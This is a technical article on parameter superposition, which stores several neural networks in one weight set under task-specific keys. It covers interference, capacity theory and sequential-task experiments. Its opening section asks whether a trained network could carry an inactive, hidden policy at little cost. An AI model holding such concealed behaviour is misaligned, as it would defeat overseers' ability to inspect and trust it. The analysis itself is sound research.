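# Storing many neural networks in one set of weights with task-specific keys

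## How one weight matrix can hold several networks

Parameter superposition stores several neural networks in a single set of weights. The method applies a different transformation to each network's weights, such as a rotation or a random pattern of sign changes, and stores the sum of the results. Undoing one network's transformation on that sum recovers the network, with the others mixed in as noise. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) introduced the method under this name in *Superposition of many models into one*. They wanted a network to learn one task after another without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier tasks. They call the transformation a "context" but also compare it to a key, which is the plainer term.

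If this method can fit many networks into the space of one, then perhaps a trained network could also carry an inactive policy with almost no extra capacity. An inactive policy is a way of behaving that is stored in the weights but does not produce the outputs in current conditions. Whether this follows depends on what the shared weights hold and what it takes to extract one network from them.

### Why plain addition fails

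A neural network is a chain of layers. In its simplest form a layer takes a list of M numbers, x, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to produce N new numbers:

y = Wx

Each row of W holds the weights of one neuron, whose output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The number of inputs, M, is the width of the layer. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones.

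Suppose someone trains two networks of the same design, one to recognise handwritten digits and one to recognise items of clothing. The result is two weight tables of identical shape with different numbers in them, and keeping both takes twice the memory of keeping one. Since the shapes match, nothing stops anyone from adding the tables entry by entry. The trouble appears when the sum meets an input:

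(W₁ + W₂)x = W₁x + W₂x

The layer now outputs the sum of both networks' answers, and nobody can tell from a total of 8 whether the digit network contributed 4 or 1. In a deep network the error also compounds, because the ReLU acts on this sum and passes the next layer an input unlike any that either network was trained on.

Researchers who compute with long random vectors call the same problem the superposition catastrophe. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) illustrates it with the identity (a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d). Once all the items are in one sum, there is no way to tell which ones belonged together. Researchers in that field address this by marking each item before adding it, and parameter superposition does the same with weights.

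### Storage and retrieval with a key

For each of the K models, choose an invertible M × M matrix C, the key. The stored weights are

W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹

To retrieve model k, multiply the stored sum by that model's key:

W C_k = W_k + (the sum, over every other model i, of W_i C_i⁻¹ C_k)

For model k, the key and its inverse cancel, which recovers W_k intact. The combined transformation C_i⁻¹C_k scrambles every other model's weights, but they still add an error to each output, called interference. Random keys turn what would otherwise be the other models' coherent outputs into a mix of positive and negative terms that largely cancel, and the cancellation improves as the layer gets wider.

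Nothing in the equations selects k. Whoever runs the network has to supply the right key along with the input.

There are two ways to carry out the retrieval. One is to unscramble the weights and then apply them to x. The other uses the fact that matrix products can be regrouped:

(W C_k)x = W(C_k x)

The key can be applied to the input instead of the stored weights. The output is the same, but this can take much less computation. If the key only multiplies each of the M inputs by its own factor, keying the input takes M multiplications, while keying all the weights takes M × N.

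Cheung and colleagues also base their geometric explanation on this version. Natural inputs such as photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all possible inputs, since almost any random grid of pixels looks like static. A key rotates one task's inputs into one region of that space, and a different key rotates another task's inputs into a region nearly at right angles to the first. A single matrix can then respond differently to each region. The explanation depends on the inputs leaving most of the space empty, which Cheung and colleagues consider a mild assumption for images and speech.

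### Four weights worked through

Take a single neuron with four inputs, and two models of it:

- Model 1 has the weights w₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1).
- Model 2 has the weights w₂ = (2, 0, 1, 1).

Each model alone gives 4 on the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are patterns of signs, (+, −, +, −) for model 1 and (+, +, −, −) for model 2. A sign key is its own inverse because flipping a sign twice restores it.

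Keying turns w₁ into (1, −1, 1, −1) and w₂ into (2, 0, −1, −1). Memory holds only their sum, (3, −1, 0, −2).

To run model 1, we flip the sign of each entry in the stored sum where the first key is −1. This gives (3, 1, 0, 2), so the output on x is 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 6. The true value is 4, so the interference is 2. Applying the key to the input instead gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and the dot product of this with the stored sum is also 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 6.

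Flipping by the second key to run model 2 gives (3, −1, 0, 2), and the output is 3 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 4, which is exactly right. Adding the weights without keys would have given (3, 1, 2, 2) and an output of 8 for both models.

Model 1's answer is off by 2, while model 2's is exact, because the other model's weights cancel only when model 2 runs. When model 1 runs, the two keys together multiply w₂ by the signs (+, −, −, +), which gives (2, 0, −1, 1), and these terms add up to 2. When model 2 runs, the same signs turn w₁ into (1, −1, −1, 1), which adds up to 0. The keys are orthogonal in both cases, since their product has as many pluses as minuses. But orthogonal keys guarantee full cancellation only if the terms to cancel are equally large, as they are in w₁ but not in w₂.

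The exact answer for model 2 also depended on the input. The retrieved weights (3, −1, 0, 2) differ from the true weights (2, 0, 1, 1) by 1 in every entry. With x = (1, 0, 0, 0), retrieval gives 3 for both models, but the true values are 1 for model 1 and 2 for model 2. The errors in retrieved weights tend to cancel in the sum that a neuron computes, but a sum of only four terms leaves little room for cancelling.

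### Kinds of key and what they cost

A useful key must scramble the weights thoroughly, and undoing the scrambling must not amplify the noise. Cheung and colleagues therefore use transformations that preserve vector length. The most general is a full rotation, a matrix drawn uniformly at random from all M × M orthogonal matrices (a set that also includes reflections). Each scrambled weight is then a mixture of all the original weights in its row.

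A permutation is a much simpler member of the same family. It only reorders the weights, so a list of M positions describes it. The paper mentions permutations as an option but does not test them, and the four-weight example shows a weakness. With x = (1, 1, 1, 1), any reordering of w₂ still gives a total of 4, so retrieval under permutation keys would give 8, no better than plain addition. Reordering produces cancellation only when the products of weights and inputs already include positive and negative values in similar amounts.

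The remaining keys multiply each input by its own factor without changing the order of the inputs. In the complex version, every factor is a complex number of length 1 at a random angle, so the key is a list of M angles and the weights become complex. In a variant, all models share one list of angles, and model k raises each factor to the power k, which multiplies its angle by k. Each new model then adds only the number k. Sign keys restrict the angles to 0 and 180 degrees, so every factor is +1 or −1. They work with ordinary real-valued weights, and Cheung and colleagues use them for most of their experiments because they are the easiest to implement.

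Cheung and colleagues count the extra numbers for each new model as M² for a rotation, M for phases or signs, and 1 for powers. M must be the number of inputs here, because the key acts on the inputs, although they use M for the number of outputs when they first define W. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs that holds ten models, their formulas give the totals below. The permutation row, which is not in their table, counts one number per position.

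| Way of storing | Extra numbers per new model | Total for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate weight tables | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Full rotations | 1,000,000 | 11,000,000 |
| Permutations | 1,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Complex phases | 1,000 | 2,010,000 |
| Powers of one phase vector | 1 | 2,001,009 |
| Signs | 1,000 | 1,010,000 |

Full rotations take more storage than keeping the models separate. For a layer with about as many outputs as inputs, a rotation matrix is as large as the layer's weight matrix, so each new key takes up the space saved by sharing. Leaving the first model unkeyed reduces the total to ten million, which is still no gain. Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) note in *RanDeS* that the storage can be avoided by keeping only the seed, the short starting number from which a random generator can rebuild the whole matrix. Rotating an input of length M still takes M²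 multiplications, about as many as the layer itself.

The two complex versions double the size of the shared weight matrix, because each complex weight consists of two real numbers. With only two models, they therefore save nothing over separate storage. The sign version avoids this doubling, and the table overstates the storage it needs, because each sign takes one bit, while a weight usually takes 16 or 32.

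### From one layer to a whole network

A real network has many layers, and each gets its own key for each model. In the notation of Cheung and colleagues, with g for the non-linear step, ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, and c(k) for the list of factors in model k's key, layer l computes

x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = g( W⁽ˡ⁾ ( c(k)⁽ˡ⁾ ⊙ x⁽ˡ⁾ ) )

Each layer applies its own key to its input, then the shared weights, then the non-linearity. Each layer also adds interference to whatever its input already carries from earlier layers.

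Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image and gives one output at each position. In these layers, keying the weights takes less computation than keying the input. A layer with 64 input channels and 3 × 3 kernels needs a key of 576 signs, which all its kernels can share. A 32 × 32 input with 64 channels has 65,536 entries, all of which would have to be keyed for every image. Cheung and colleagues justify keying the weights instead of the input by regrouping the products, as in ordinary layers. This regrouping is exact for a key that varies only from channel to channel. Their key also varies across positions within the kernel, so no fixed key on the input is equivalent to it, because nearly every pixel passes under every position of the kernel. Storage and retrieval still work because the signs cancel within the kernel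 itself.

### The origin in associative memory

The method of scrambling patterns with random vectors, adding them together and unscrambling one of them is older than its use on network weights. Cheung and colleagues view the weights as a memory and the contexts as keys to it, and they say this view was inspired by Pentti Kanerva's work on associative memory, in which one pattern serves as the address of another. Kanerva's *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009) sets out an arithmetic for random vectors of 10,000 bits. Two such vectors differ in about 5,000 places, and fewer than one in a million differ from a given vector in fewer than 4,760 places. A new random vector is therefore almost certain to be unrelated to all earlier ones, so the vectors can be chosen without coordination. Random keys can be chosen the same way, so adding an eleventh model requires no change to the first ten keys.

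Kanerva's example of a data record has the same form as the stored sum of weights. Let X, Y and Z be random vectors for the fields name, sex and year of birth, and let A, B and C be vectors for the values "Mary Myrtle", female and 1966. The record is

H = X∗A + Y∗B + Z∗C

where the asterisk stands for multiplication entry by entry. With entries of +1 and −1 this multiplication is precisely a sign key. Multiplying H by X cancels the X in the first term and leaves A plus two products that resemble nothing in memory and so act as noise. Put keys in place of the fields and weight tables in place of the values, and H becomes W. Kanerva shows that permutations can do the scrambling too.

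After unscrambling, Kanerva compares the noisy result with a catalogue of all valid vectors and takes the nearest, which restores A exactly. Weight storage lacks this step because a catalogue of the original networks would take up all the memory that the method saves, so a retrieved network has to run on its noisy weights. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) uses random keys to add up the internal codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Instead of a catalogue, it uses a second network trained to recover the code from the noise.

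### How keyed storage differs from averaging, masks and feature superposition

Adding or averaging weights without keys can still work in some cases. The field that studies this, model merging, aims to combine several networks into one directly in weight space (Crisostomi, *Model Merging*, 2026). *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026) notes that simple averaging can work well when the networks share an initialization, as they do when fine-tuned from the same starting point, and lie in a compatible region of the loss landscape (the error as a function of the weights).

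Networks trained from different starting points usually lack this compatibility, partly because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that reordering the neurons leaves a network's function unchanged, yet the straight line from the original weights to the reordered ones tends to pass through a region of high error. Averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself can therefore fail. Merging methods deal with this by aligning the neurons before combining the networks, whereas keyed storage makes the networks as unlike each other as possible.

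Very wide networks are a known exception. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of independently trained networks without aligning them, and found that accuracy approached that of the originals once the networks were wide enough. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, at 32 times its normal width, the averaged network lost about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images. It behaved like a vote between the two originals, because its outputs were close to a scaled sum of theirs. This sum, which caused the trouble described above, helps when both networks are trained for the same task but is useless when one classifies digits and the other classifies clothing.

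Merging fine-tuned models for different tasks lies in between. A fine-tuned model's delta is the difference between its weights and those of the pretrained model it started from. The usual method sums the deltas, multiplies the total by a scaling factor, and adds the result to the pretrained weights. Zhou and colleagues show that restoring one model's delta to full strength requires a factor of 1, which also brings in every other delta at full strength. A merged network is a compromise that serves all tasks with one fixed set of weights, whereas keyed storage produces different working weights for each task but requires knowing which task it is.

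Masks also give each task its own working weights. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) keep a network's random weights fixed and learn a mask for each task, a pattern of zeros and ones that switches connections off or leaves them on. Because the weights never change, learning a new task cannot disturb an old one, and in one setting the method handled 2,500 tasks. On a benchmark that splits ImageNet into separate tasks, their largest version reached 89.6 percent accuracy with 195 megabytes, while separately trained networks reached 92.6 percent with about 10,200 megabytes.

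Masks take more storage per task than sign keys. A mask has one bit for every weight and a sign key has one bit for every input, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million bits for a mask and a thousand for a key, before any compression. *ImpressLearn* (2022) lists this memory use as a drawback of such masks, along with the fact that nothing learned on one task helps with the next. A mask contains everything the network has learned about its task, because the weights under it are random. With sign keys, everything learned is in the shared weights, and any other random key would have worked as well. Some current merging methods combine the approaches. For example, EMR-Merging, which *CrossMean* (2026) describes in its survey of related work, keeps one shared delta, plus a light mask and a rescaling factor for each task.

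The word "superposition" has another meaning in research on the inner workings of networks, where it concerns a network's activations, the numbers that pass through it while it runs. A network can represent more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few features are present at once. It happens within one network during ordinary training, without a key. *Circuits in Superposition*, a mathematical study from Apollo Research, comes closer to keyed storage because it examines how many small networks could fit into a larger one by such overlapping. A follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changed the construction because the errors grew too much over several layers.

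The phrase "superposition in parameter space" can also describe overlap without keys. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) uses it for several learned solutions that come to overlap in one network's weights as it trains on several arithmetic tasks. Parameter superposition, as Cheung and colleagues define it, separates the models with keys that someone chose and applied from outside.

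## Theory: how interference grows with the number of models and the width

A retrieved network runs on noisy weights, so its usefulness depends on how large the interference is compared with the correct output. In an appendix, Cheung and colleagues estimate this ratio for a single neuron. The result depends heavily on how well the neuron's weights match its inputs.

### The average error is zero

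Let w be a neuron's weights in the model to be retrieved, v the same neuron's weights in another stored model, and x the input. Each is a list of M numbers. The correct output is the dot product w · x. With sign keys, the other model adds the error

b₁v₁x₁ + b₂v₂x₂ + … + b_M v_M x_M

Each b is the product of two signs, one from each model's key. The signs are independent and random, so each b is +1 or −1 with equal probability and averages to zero. The error therefore averages to zero too.

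Cheung and colleagues prove the same result for complex phases and rotations. A complex factor at a random angle is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. A random rotation makes v equally likely to point in any direction, so its dot product with x is positive as often as negative.

These averages are over random draws of the keys. In practice the keys stay fixed after one draw, so a given input produces the same error every time and repeated runs do not average it away. If all the images in a task share a feature, such as a bright centre, that feature adds the same offset to a neuron's output for every image.

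### The typical size of the error

To find the typical size of the error, we square it and average over the keys. Squaring gives one term for every pair of positions i and j:

b_i b_j × v_i x_i × v_j x_j

If i and j differ, the two signs are independent and their product averages to zero. If i and j are the same, the product is 1. Only the squares remain, so the variance (the average squared error) is

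v₁²x₁² + v₂²x₂² + … + v_M²x_M²

For rotations, the variance is exactly ‖v‖²‖x‖²/M, where ‖v‖ is the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A random rotation keeps the length of v but randomises its direction. The squared cosines between any direction and M perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine between a random direction and x averages 1/M. Sign keys give the same variance as long as the large entries of v do not tend to be in the same positions as the large entries of x.

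Each additional model has its own independent key, so the variances add up. If the neuron's weights have the same length ‖w‖ in all K models, the total is

noise variance = (K − 1) ‖w‖² ‖x‖² / M

Interference does not depend on how similar the models are. Fifty copies of one network stored under fifty random keys interfere with one another as much as fifty unrelated networks with weights of the same size.

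The formula fits the earlier example with four weights. When model 1 runs on x = (1, 1, 1, 1), the other model's weights (2, 0, 1, 1) give a variance of 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the typical error is about 2.4, compared with an actual error of 2. When model 2 runs, the variance is 4 and the typical error is 2, so model 2's exact answer in the example was due to a lucky choice of keys.

### Signal against noise

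The correct output can be written as w · x = η‖w‖‖x‖, taking η as the size of the cosine between the weights and the input and ignoring the sign. This is the alignment. It is 1 when the weights point along the input and 0 when they are perpendicular to it. The squared signal is η²‖w‖²‖x‖², and dividing it by the noise variance gives

signal-to-noise ratio = Mη² / (K − 1)

This ratio follows directly from Cheung and colleagues' variance for rotations, although they do not write it down. They say instead that the keys weaken each model's interference by a factor proportional to 1/√M. Relative to the correct output, the full factor is 1/(η√M), so a small η can cancel the benefit of a large M.

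With 50 models in one layer, the formula gives these values:

| Width M | Alignment η | Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical error as a share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 31% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 88% |
| 2,048 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 155% |

A layer twice as wide can hold about twice as many models at the same ratio. Alignment matters more because the ratio depends on its square. Reducing alignment from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the ratio by a factor of 25, while reducing the width from 2,048 to 256 lowers it by a factor of 8.

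The ratio also holds only when the models' weights have equal length. If the other models' weights are twice as long as the retrieved model's, the ratio falls to a quarter of its value. This is one reason to pack small deltas instead of whole models.

### Why the weights must be aligned with the inputs

Suppose a neuron's weights have no particular relation to its input. Two unrelated directions in M dimensions have a squared cosine of about 1/M, so η² ≈ 1/M and the ratio becomes

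M × (1/M) / (K − 1) = 1 / (K − 1)

Adding a second model makes the noise as strong as the signal, whether the layer has 100 inputs or 100,000, because the width cancels out of their ratio. The keys turn the other models' weights into random directions, so the signal stands out only if the retrieved weights respond to the input more strongly than a random direction would.

Cheung and colleagues assume this condition holds. In their second proposition, the interference is small compared with the signal "if η is large". They repeat the condition in the proofs for signs and rotations, but they don't measure η in any of the experiments.

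The paper's algebra makes it hard to see how much depends on this assumption. The proposition gives each model's variance as about 1/M, in units of ‖w‖²‖x‖², but the proofs end with η²/M for signs and η/M for phases. Both proofs assume that every product of a weight and an input has size η/M, in units of ‖w‖‖x‖, which should give η²/M in both cases. The η/M therefore looks like a slip.

The value η²/M is the smallest that sign keys can produce, and only when all the products are equal, including their signs. In unaligned weights, positive and negative products cancel, so the individual products are much larger than η/M. Alignment therefore matters, because without it the noise does not shrink together with the signal, and 1/M is the safer estimate.

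Alignment can be high when inputs fill only a few dimensions. Suppose a task's inputs and the neuron's weights both lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the M available dimensions. Even a random direction in that subspace has a squared cosine of about 1/d with a typical input, so the ratio becomes roughly M / (d(K − 1)). With M = 2,048 and K = 50, signal and noise are equally strong at about d = 42. Training can raise the alignment further by tuning neurons to common patterns in the inputs.

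Any part of the weights outside this space adds nothing to the signal, because its dot product with the task's inputs is zero. But it still lengthens the weight vector and so adds noise to every other model. Some of it can remain from the random starting weights. In plain gradient descent, each update to a neuron's weights is a multiple of its inputs, so training does not change the weights in directions the inputs never take.

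Keyed storage therefore relies on capacity that the individual tasks leave unused. If a task's inputs fill all M dimensions evenly and its neurons have to respond to all of them, η² is near 1/M for a typical input, and a second model can't be stored at a useful ratio.

### When the choice of key changes the noise

Sign keys have a weakness that rotations lack, because they leave every weight at its original position. Suppose only ten of a layer's 1,000 inputs are active, and every model puts its large weights on those ten. If the activity and the weights are both spread evenly over the ten, the variance is ‖v‖²‖x‖²/10 instead of ‖v‖²‖x‖²/1,000, because the errors average out over only ten terms. A rotation spreads v over all 1,000 positions and keeps the variance at its usual value. The earlier example went wrong on x = (1, 0, 0, 0) for the same reason, since there was only one product and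 no others to cancel it.

Keys made from powers of one phase vector satisfy the same variance formula as independent phase keys. The combined key of two models is the phase vector raised to the difference between their index numbers. Raising a uniformly random phase to any nonzero whole power gives another uniformly random phase, so the interference still has mean zero, and the contributions of different models to it are uncorrelated. Powers of one sign vector don't work as keys, because the square of every sign is +1.

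Permutations behave differently, and Cheung and colleagues do not cover them in their propositions. A random reordering of v puts every weight at every position equally often. Each input therefore meets the average weight, and the average error is

M × mean(v) × mean(x)

This is zero only if the weights or the inputs average to zero. After a ReLU, no input is negative, so the mean input is above zero in any active layer, and even a small average weight can produce a large offset. Suppose the inputs to a layer of width 2,048 are normally distributed with negative values set to zero, and the average weight is a twentieth of the weights' standard deviation. One other model then adds a fixed offset about 1.5 times as large as its random noise. With 49 other models whose average weights have the same sign, the offsets add up while the noise partly cancels, so the total offset is about 11 times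 the total noise.

A simple way to remove the offset is to subtract each neuron's average weight before applying the key and store that average separately, which takes one extra number per neuron for each model. The remaining noise is somewhat lower than with sign keys, because the common positive part of the inputs no longer contributes to it.

Similar keys also cause an error that does not shrink as width grows. If two sign keys agree at 60 percent of positions instead of 50, their product averages 0.2, so on average a fifth of the other model's full output is added to the result. In one variant, Cheung and colleagues deliberately create this overlap by averaging the phases of neighbouring keys, so that similar tasks can share what they learn.

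Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate the two kinds of error for a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. For N stored pairs and R features per key, the interference is approximately

(N − 1)/R + the sum of the squared overlaps with all other keys

Adding features reduces the first term, which has the same form as the noise in keyed weights, but not the second. If the overlaps are negligible, a cosine of 0.95 between the retrieved value and the true one requires about 9.3 features per stored pair. If the overlaps are large, adding features may never be enough, and only different keys or a different representation will help. Independent random keys avoid this problem between tasks.

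### A limit on the information per weight

Information theory gives another view of the same noise. Under sign keys, each retrieved weight is the true weight plus K − 1 others with random signs. If all weights vary equally, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single retrieved weight is 1/(K − 1). Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise then limits what the retrieved weight can reveal about the true one to

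½ log₂(1 + 1/(K − 1)) bits

| Models K | Bits per weight for each model | Bits per stored weight, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.73 |

Adding models divides a roughly constant amount of information into smaller shares. At K = 50, a neuron with 2,048 inputs can hold about 30 bits per model, spread over all its weights. That is enough only if what the neuron computes for each task has a very short description.

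This calculation treats the other models as Gaussian noise, so it is an illustration rather than a bound on every possible scheme. A decoder that used more information about them, for example that each weight takes one of a few values, could recover more.

*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) derives the same limit for a network that multiplies each new input by a fresh random key and adds it to a single state vector. For inputs with continuous values, the recoverable information approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per entry of the vector, as the number of stored values grows. As K grows, the total for keyed weights approaches the same number.

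The two calculations differ when few items are stored. Frady and colleagues get 0.5 bits per entry when signal and noise are equally strong, while two keyed models give a total of 1 bit. In their network, every stored value interferes with every other, whereas under a sign key the weights of one model do not interfere with each other.

Frady and colleagues also test an improved readout. Their standard readout multiplies the state by the key. The improved one also corrects for correlations between entries of the state, which removes much of the interference as long as the number of stored values does not exceed the number of entries in the vector. Keyed storage of K full models puts K values into every entry, far beyond this limit. A similar correction could help only if each model needed a small fraction of the numbers in its weight table.

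### Results from the theory of associative memory

Other capacity results for keyed memories depend on whether one needs to recover the stored vector itself or only to identify it among known candidates.

Frady and colleagues find that the kind of random key hardly matters for choosing among candidates. They simulate random signs with permutations, complex phases, random rotations and a binding method based on convolution. When many items are stored, the same formula predicts the accuracy for every kind of key. In this formula, the gap between the correct candidate's score and a wrong one's is √(M/K) standard deviations of the noise, where M is the length of the vector and K is the number of stored items. The permutations do not cause the problem described above, because their random code vectors average to zero. Even if the average were not zero, it would add the same offset to every candidate's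 score, so the same candidate would still score highest. In a hidden layer, however, an offset changes the value that a neuron passes on.

Their analysis also shows how large the gap has to be. For D candidates and a small error rate e, the square of the gap, measured in standard deviations of the noise, must be about

4 × (ln(D − 1) − ln(2e))

For the output layer of a classifier with ten classes and a 1 percent error rate, the formula gives about 24, so the correct score has to lead by about five standard deviations. With 1,000 classes, it has to lead by about 6.6. The formula assumes independent noise of equal size on all the scores, which is only approximately true in a real network. But it explains why a classifier can tolerate fairly noisy outputs, since small errors don't change the prediction as long as the correct class still has the highest score.

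Two recent papers determine the maximum capacity of a single square matrix that associates inputs with outputs. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies n random input vectors, each paired with a random target vector. Retrieval succeeds if each input gives its own target a higher score than all the others. For an M × M matrix, some choice of weights achieves this for all n pairs if M²/(n ln n) is above 2, and no choice does if it is below 2. The simplest way to store the pairs, summing the products of inputs and targets, is certain to work in large matrices once the ratio exceeds 8.

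At a width of 2,048, these thresholds correspond to about 174,000 pairs for the best matrix and about 49,000 for the guaranteed range of the plain sum. Fifty tasks sharing the matrix equally would get at most about 3,500 pairs each. These figures are rough because the theorems describe the limit of very large matrices. The logarithm appears because getting every answer right requires the correct target to beat the highest score that any of n competitors reaches by chance.

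Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reach the same threshold by a different method and explain how the best weights outperform the plain sum. The plain sum produces correct scores that fluctuate widely, so some are needlessly high and others too low. The best weights raise the correct scores just above those of the strongest competitors. Adding up finished models resembles the plain sum, since nothing adjusts the weights afterwards. Models trained while sharing the weights can compensate for one another's noise. Cheung and colleagues show that a gradient step on the shared weights changes the active model almost as a step on that model alone would.

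These large capacities apply only when retrieval chooses among candidates. *TANSAR* (2026), which proposes a memory for editing facts, gives a capacity of about 250,000 associations for a matrix of the same kind with random keys and width 2,048, if retrieval only has to pick the nearest of a few thousand known values. If the error vector itself has to stay small, the capacity is proportional to M instead of M². With perpendicular values of length 1 and an allowed average squared error of ε², no set of keys can store more than M(1 + ε²) associations. For ε² = 0.1 and width 2,048, this limit is about 2,250 associations, and random keys reach only about 205.

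A hidden layer is closer to the lower-capacity case, because it passes its whole output vector to the next layer without comparing it with a list of valid vectors. The ceiling also gives a rough check on the earlier estimate for low-dimensional inputs. If each task's inputs fill d dimensions, K tasks need about K × d associations, so K can be at most about M(1 + ε²)/d. Carefully designed keys might come closer to this ceiling than random ones, but they cannot remove the dependence on d.

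The results so far describe averages or very large systems. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) prove guarantees for a given failure probability at finite size. Random-sign codes with a number of entries proportional to (1/ε²) × log(1/δ) are enough to estimate the dot product of two vectors with an error of at most ε times the product of the vectors' lengths and a failure probability of δ. Covering many dot products at once adds only a logarithmic factor. For example, codes with about 1.6 times as many entries are enough to go from a thousand to a million dot products with a total failure probability of 1 percent. Random keys should follow a similar rule, so even the worst error among many neurons and inputs need not be much larger than the typical one.

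Clarkson and colleagues also examine sums that keep only the sign of each entry. It is still possible to test whether such a sum contains a given key-value pair, and the required length grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs times a logarithm. This suggests that interference, rather than numerical precision, is the main limit on keyed storage. But running a network takes more than a yes-or-no answer from its weights, and their theorem does not guarantee that a retrieved network would still work if the sum were reduced to signs.

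### What changes with depth

Although every layer adds interference, Cheung and colleagues analyse the noise from only one layer. They do not determine how many models can share a network, but they expect the number to depend on the architecture and the tasks.

Extending the single-layer formula gives a first idea of how errors develop over several layers. The extension assumes that every layer has the same width and alignment, that there is no non-linearity, and that errors from earlier layers are unrelated to the retrieved weights. The retrieved weights and each of the other K − 1 models then respond to an incoming error as weakly as to any unaligned input. At each layer, the squared error scales as K/M and the squared signal as η², so old errors fade relative to the signal only if Mη² is larger than K.

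Under these assumptions, depth affects the three cases in the table above very differently. At width 2,048 and alignment 0.5, Mη² is 512, far more than the number of models, 50. The ratio is 10.4 after the first layer and settles at about 9.4, so depth does little harm. At width 256 with the same alignment, Mη² is only 64, and the ratio falls from 1.3 to 0.73 after the second layer and eventually to about 0.3. At width 2,048 and alignment 0.1, Mη² is about 20, and the ratio falls from 0.42 to 0.12 after the second layer and continues towards zero. A deep network may therefore fail when it stores a number of models that would only degrade a single layer.

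A ReLU breaks one of these assumptions, because errors that average to zero before it no longer do so after it. If a neuron's correct input to the ReLU is exactly zero, noise pushes that input up or down equally often, but the ReLU cuts off the downward half. With Gaussian noise, the average output is then about 0.4 standard deviations of the noise instead of zero. Many neurons shift upward in this way at once, so the next layer receives a common positive error that its weights may not cancel.

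The ReLU can also remove noise. If a neuron's correct input is three standard deviations of the noise below zero, the neuron correctly outputs zero in more than 99.8 percent of cases. Which effect is stronger depends on how many neurons are near the threshold, and the single-layer theory cannot predict that number.

Harsher non-linearities can destroy the signal quickly. Clarkson and colleagues start with a random vector of signs and repeatedly add another such vector, keeping only the signs of each sum and choosing at random when the two entries cancel. An entry of the result agrees with the original vector with probability 1/2 + 1/2ʳ, where r is the number of vectors combined. This is 75 percent for two vectors, 53 percent for five and barely above chance for ten. Each new vector in this process is as strong as everything kept so far, so a keyed network should do better when its signal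 is stronger than the noise that each layer adds.

Frady and colleagues find a milder effect in their recurrent network. If its units are linear, a fixed amount of noise added at every step only reduces the retrieval score by a constant factor. If the units saturate, so that large values are clipped or squashed, older items fade as new ones arrive, much as they do when the network is designed to weaken its state at each step. But their network applies the same length-preserving transformation at every step, while a trained network has different weights in every layer and may amplify some errors and suppress others.

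## Experiments that train many tasks in sequence under different keys

The noise formula applies to models that are added together after training. In their 2019 experiments, Cheung and colleagues instead trained one set of weights on a series of tasks, switching to a new key whenever the task changed. The earlier models stay in the weights, unused, while training continues, so their accuracy at the end shows how much the later training degraded them. The networks were small, and the largest fully connected one had about 5.8 million weights.

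### Why training one model barely changes the others

A training step changes each weight slightly to reduce the error on a few examples. The gradient, which lists how the error responds to each weight, determines the step. With keyed storage, the error depends on the stored weights W only through the retrieved weights V = W C_k. The chain rule then gives

gradient for W = (gradient for V) C_kᵀ

Here C_kᵀ is the transpose of the key, which equals its inverse for any key that preserves length. If G is the gradient for V and λ is the step size, the stored weights change by −λG C_kᵀ. Retrieving model k multiplies this change by C_k, which cancels the transpose and leaves −λG, the step V would have taken as an ordinary weight matrix. Retrieving another model i gives −λG C_kᵀC_i, the same step scrambled by two keys.

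This is the third proposition of Cheung and colleagues. They state it as an approximation because the gradient comes from V, which contains interference as well as model k. Their proof assumes that this interference barely changes the model's outputs and gradients. The proof also shows why keys must preserve length. If a key doubled some weights on retrieval, training would change those retrieved weights four times as fast.

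In the earlier example with four weights, memory held (3, −1, 0, −2), and model 1 gave 6 on the input (1, 1, 1, 1) instead of the correct 4. Suppose a training step lowers each of model 1's retrieved weights by 0.2, from (3, 1, 0, 2) to (2.8, 0.8, −0.2, 1.8). Its output falls to 5.2. Model 1's signs turn this step into a change of (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2, +0.2) in memory. Model 2's signs turn that change into (−0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −0.2), which adds up to zero, so model 2 still gives 4 on this input. Without keys, its output would also have fallen by 0.8. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), only the change to the first weight affects the output, so model 2's output drops from 3 to 2.8.

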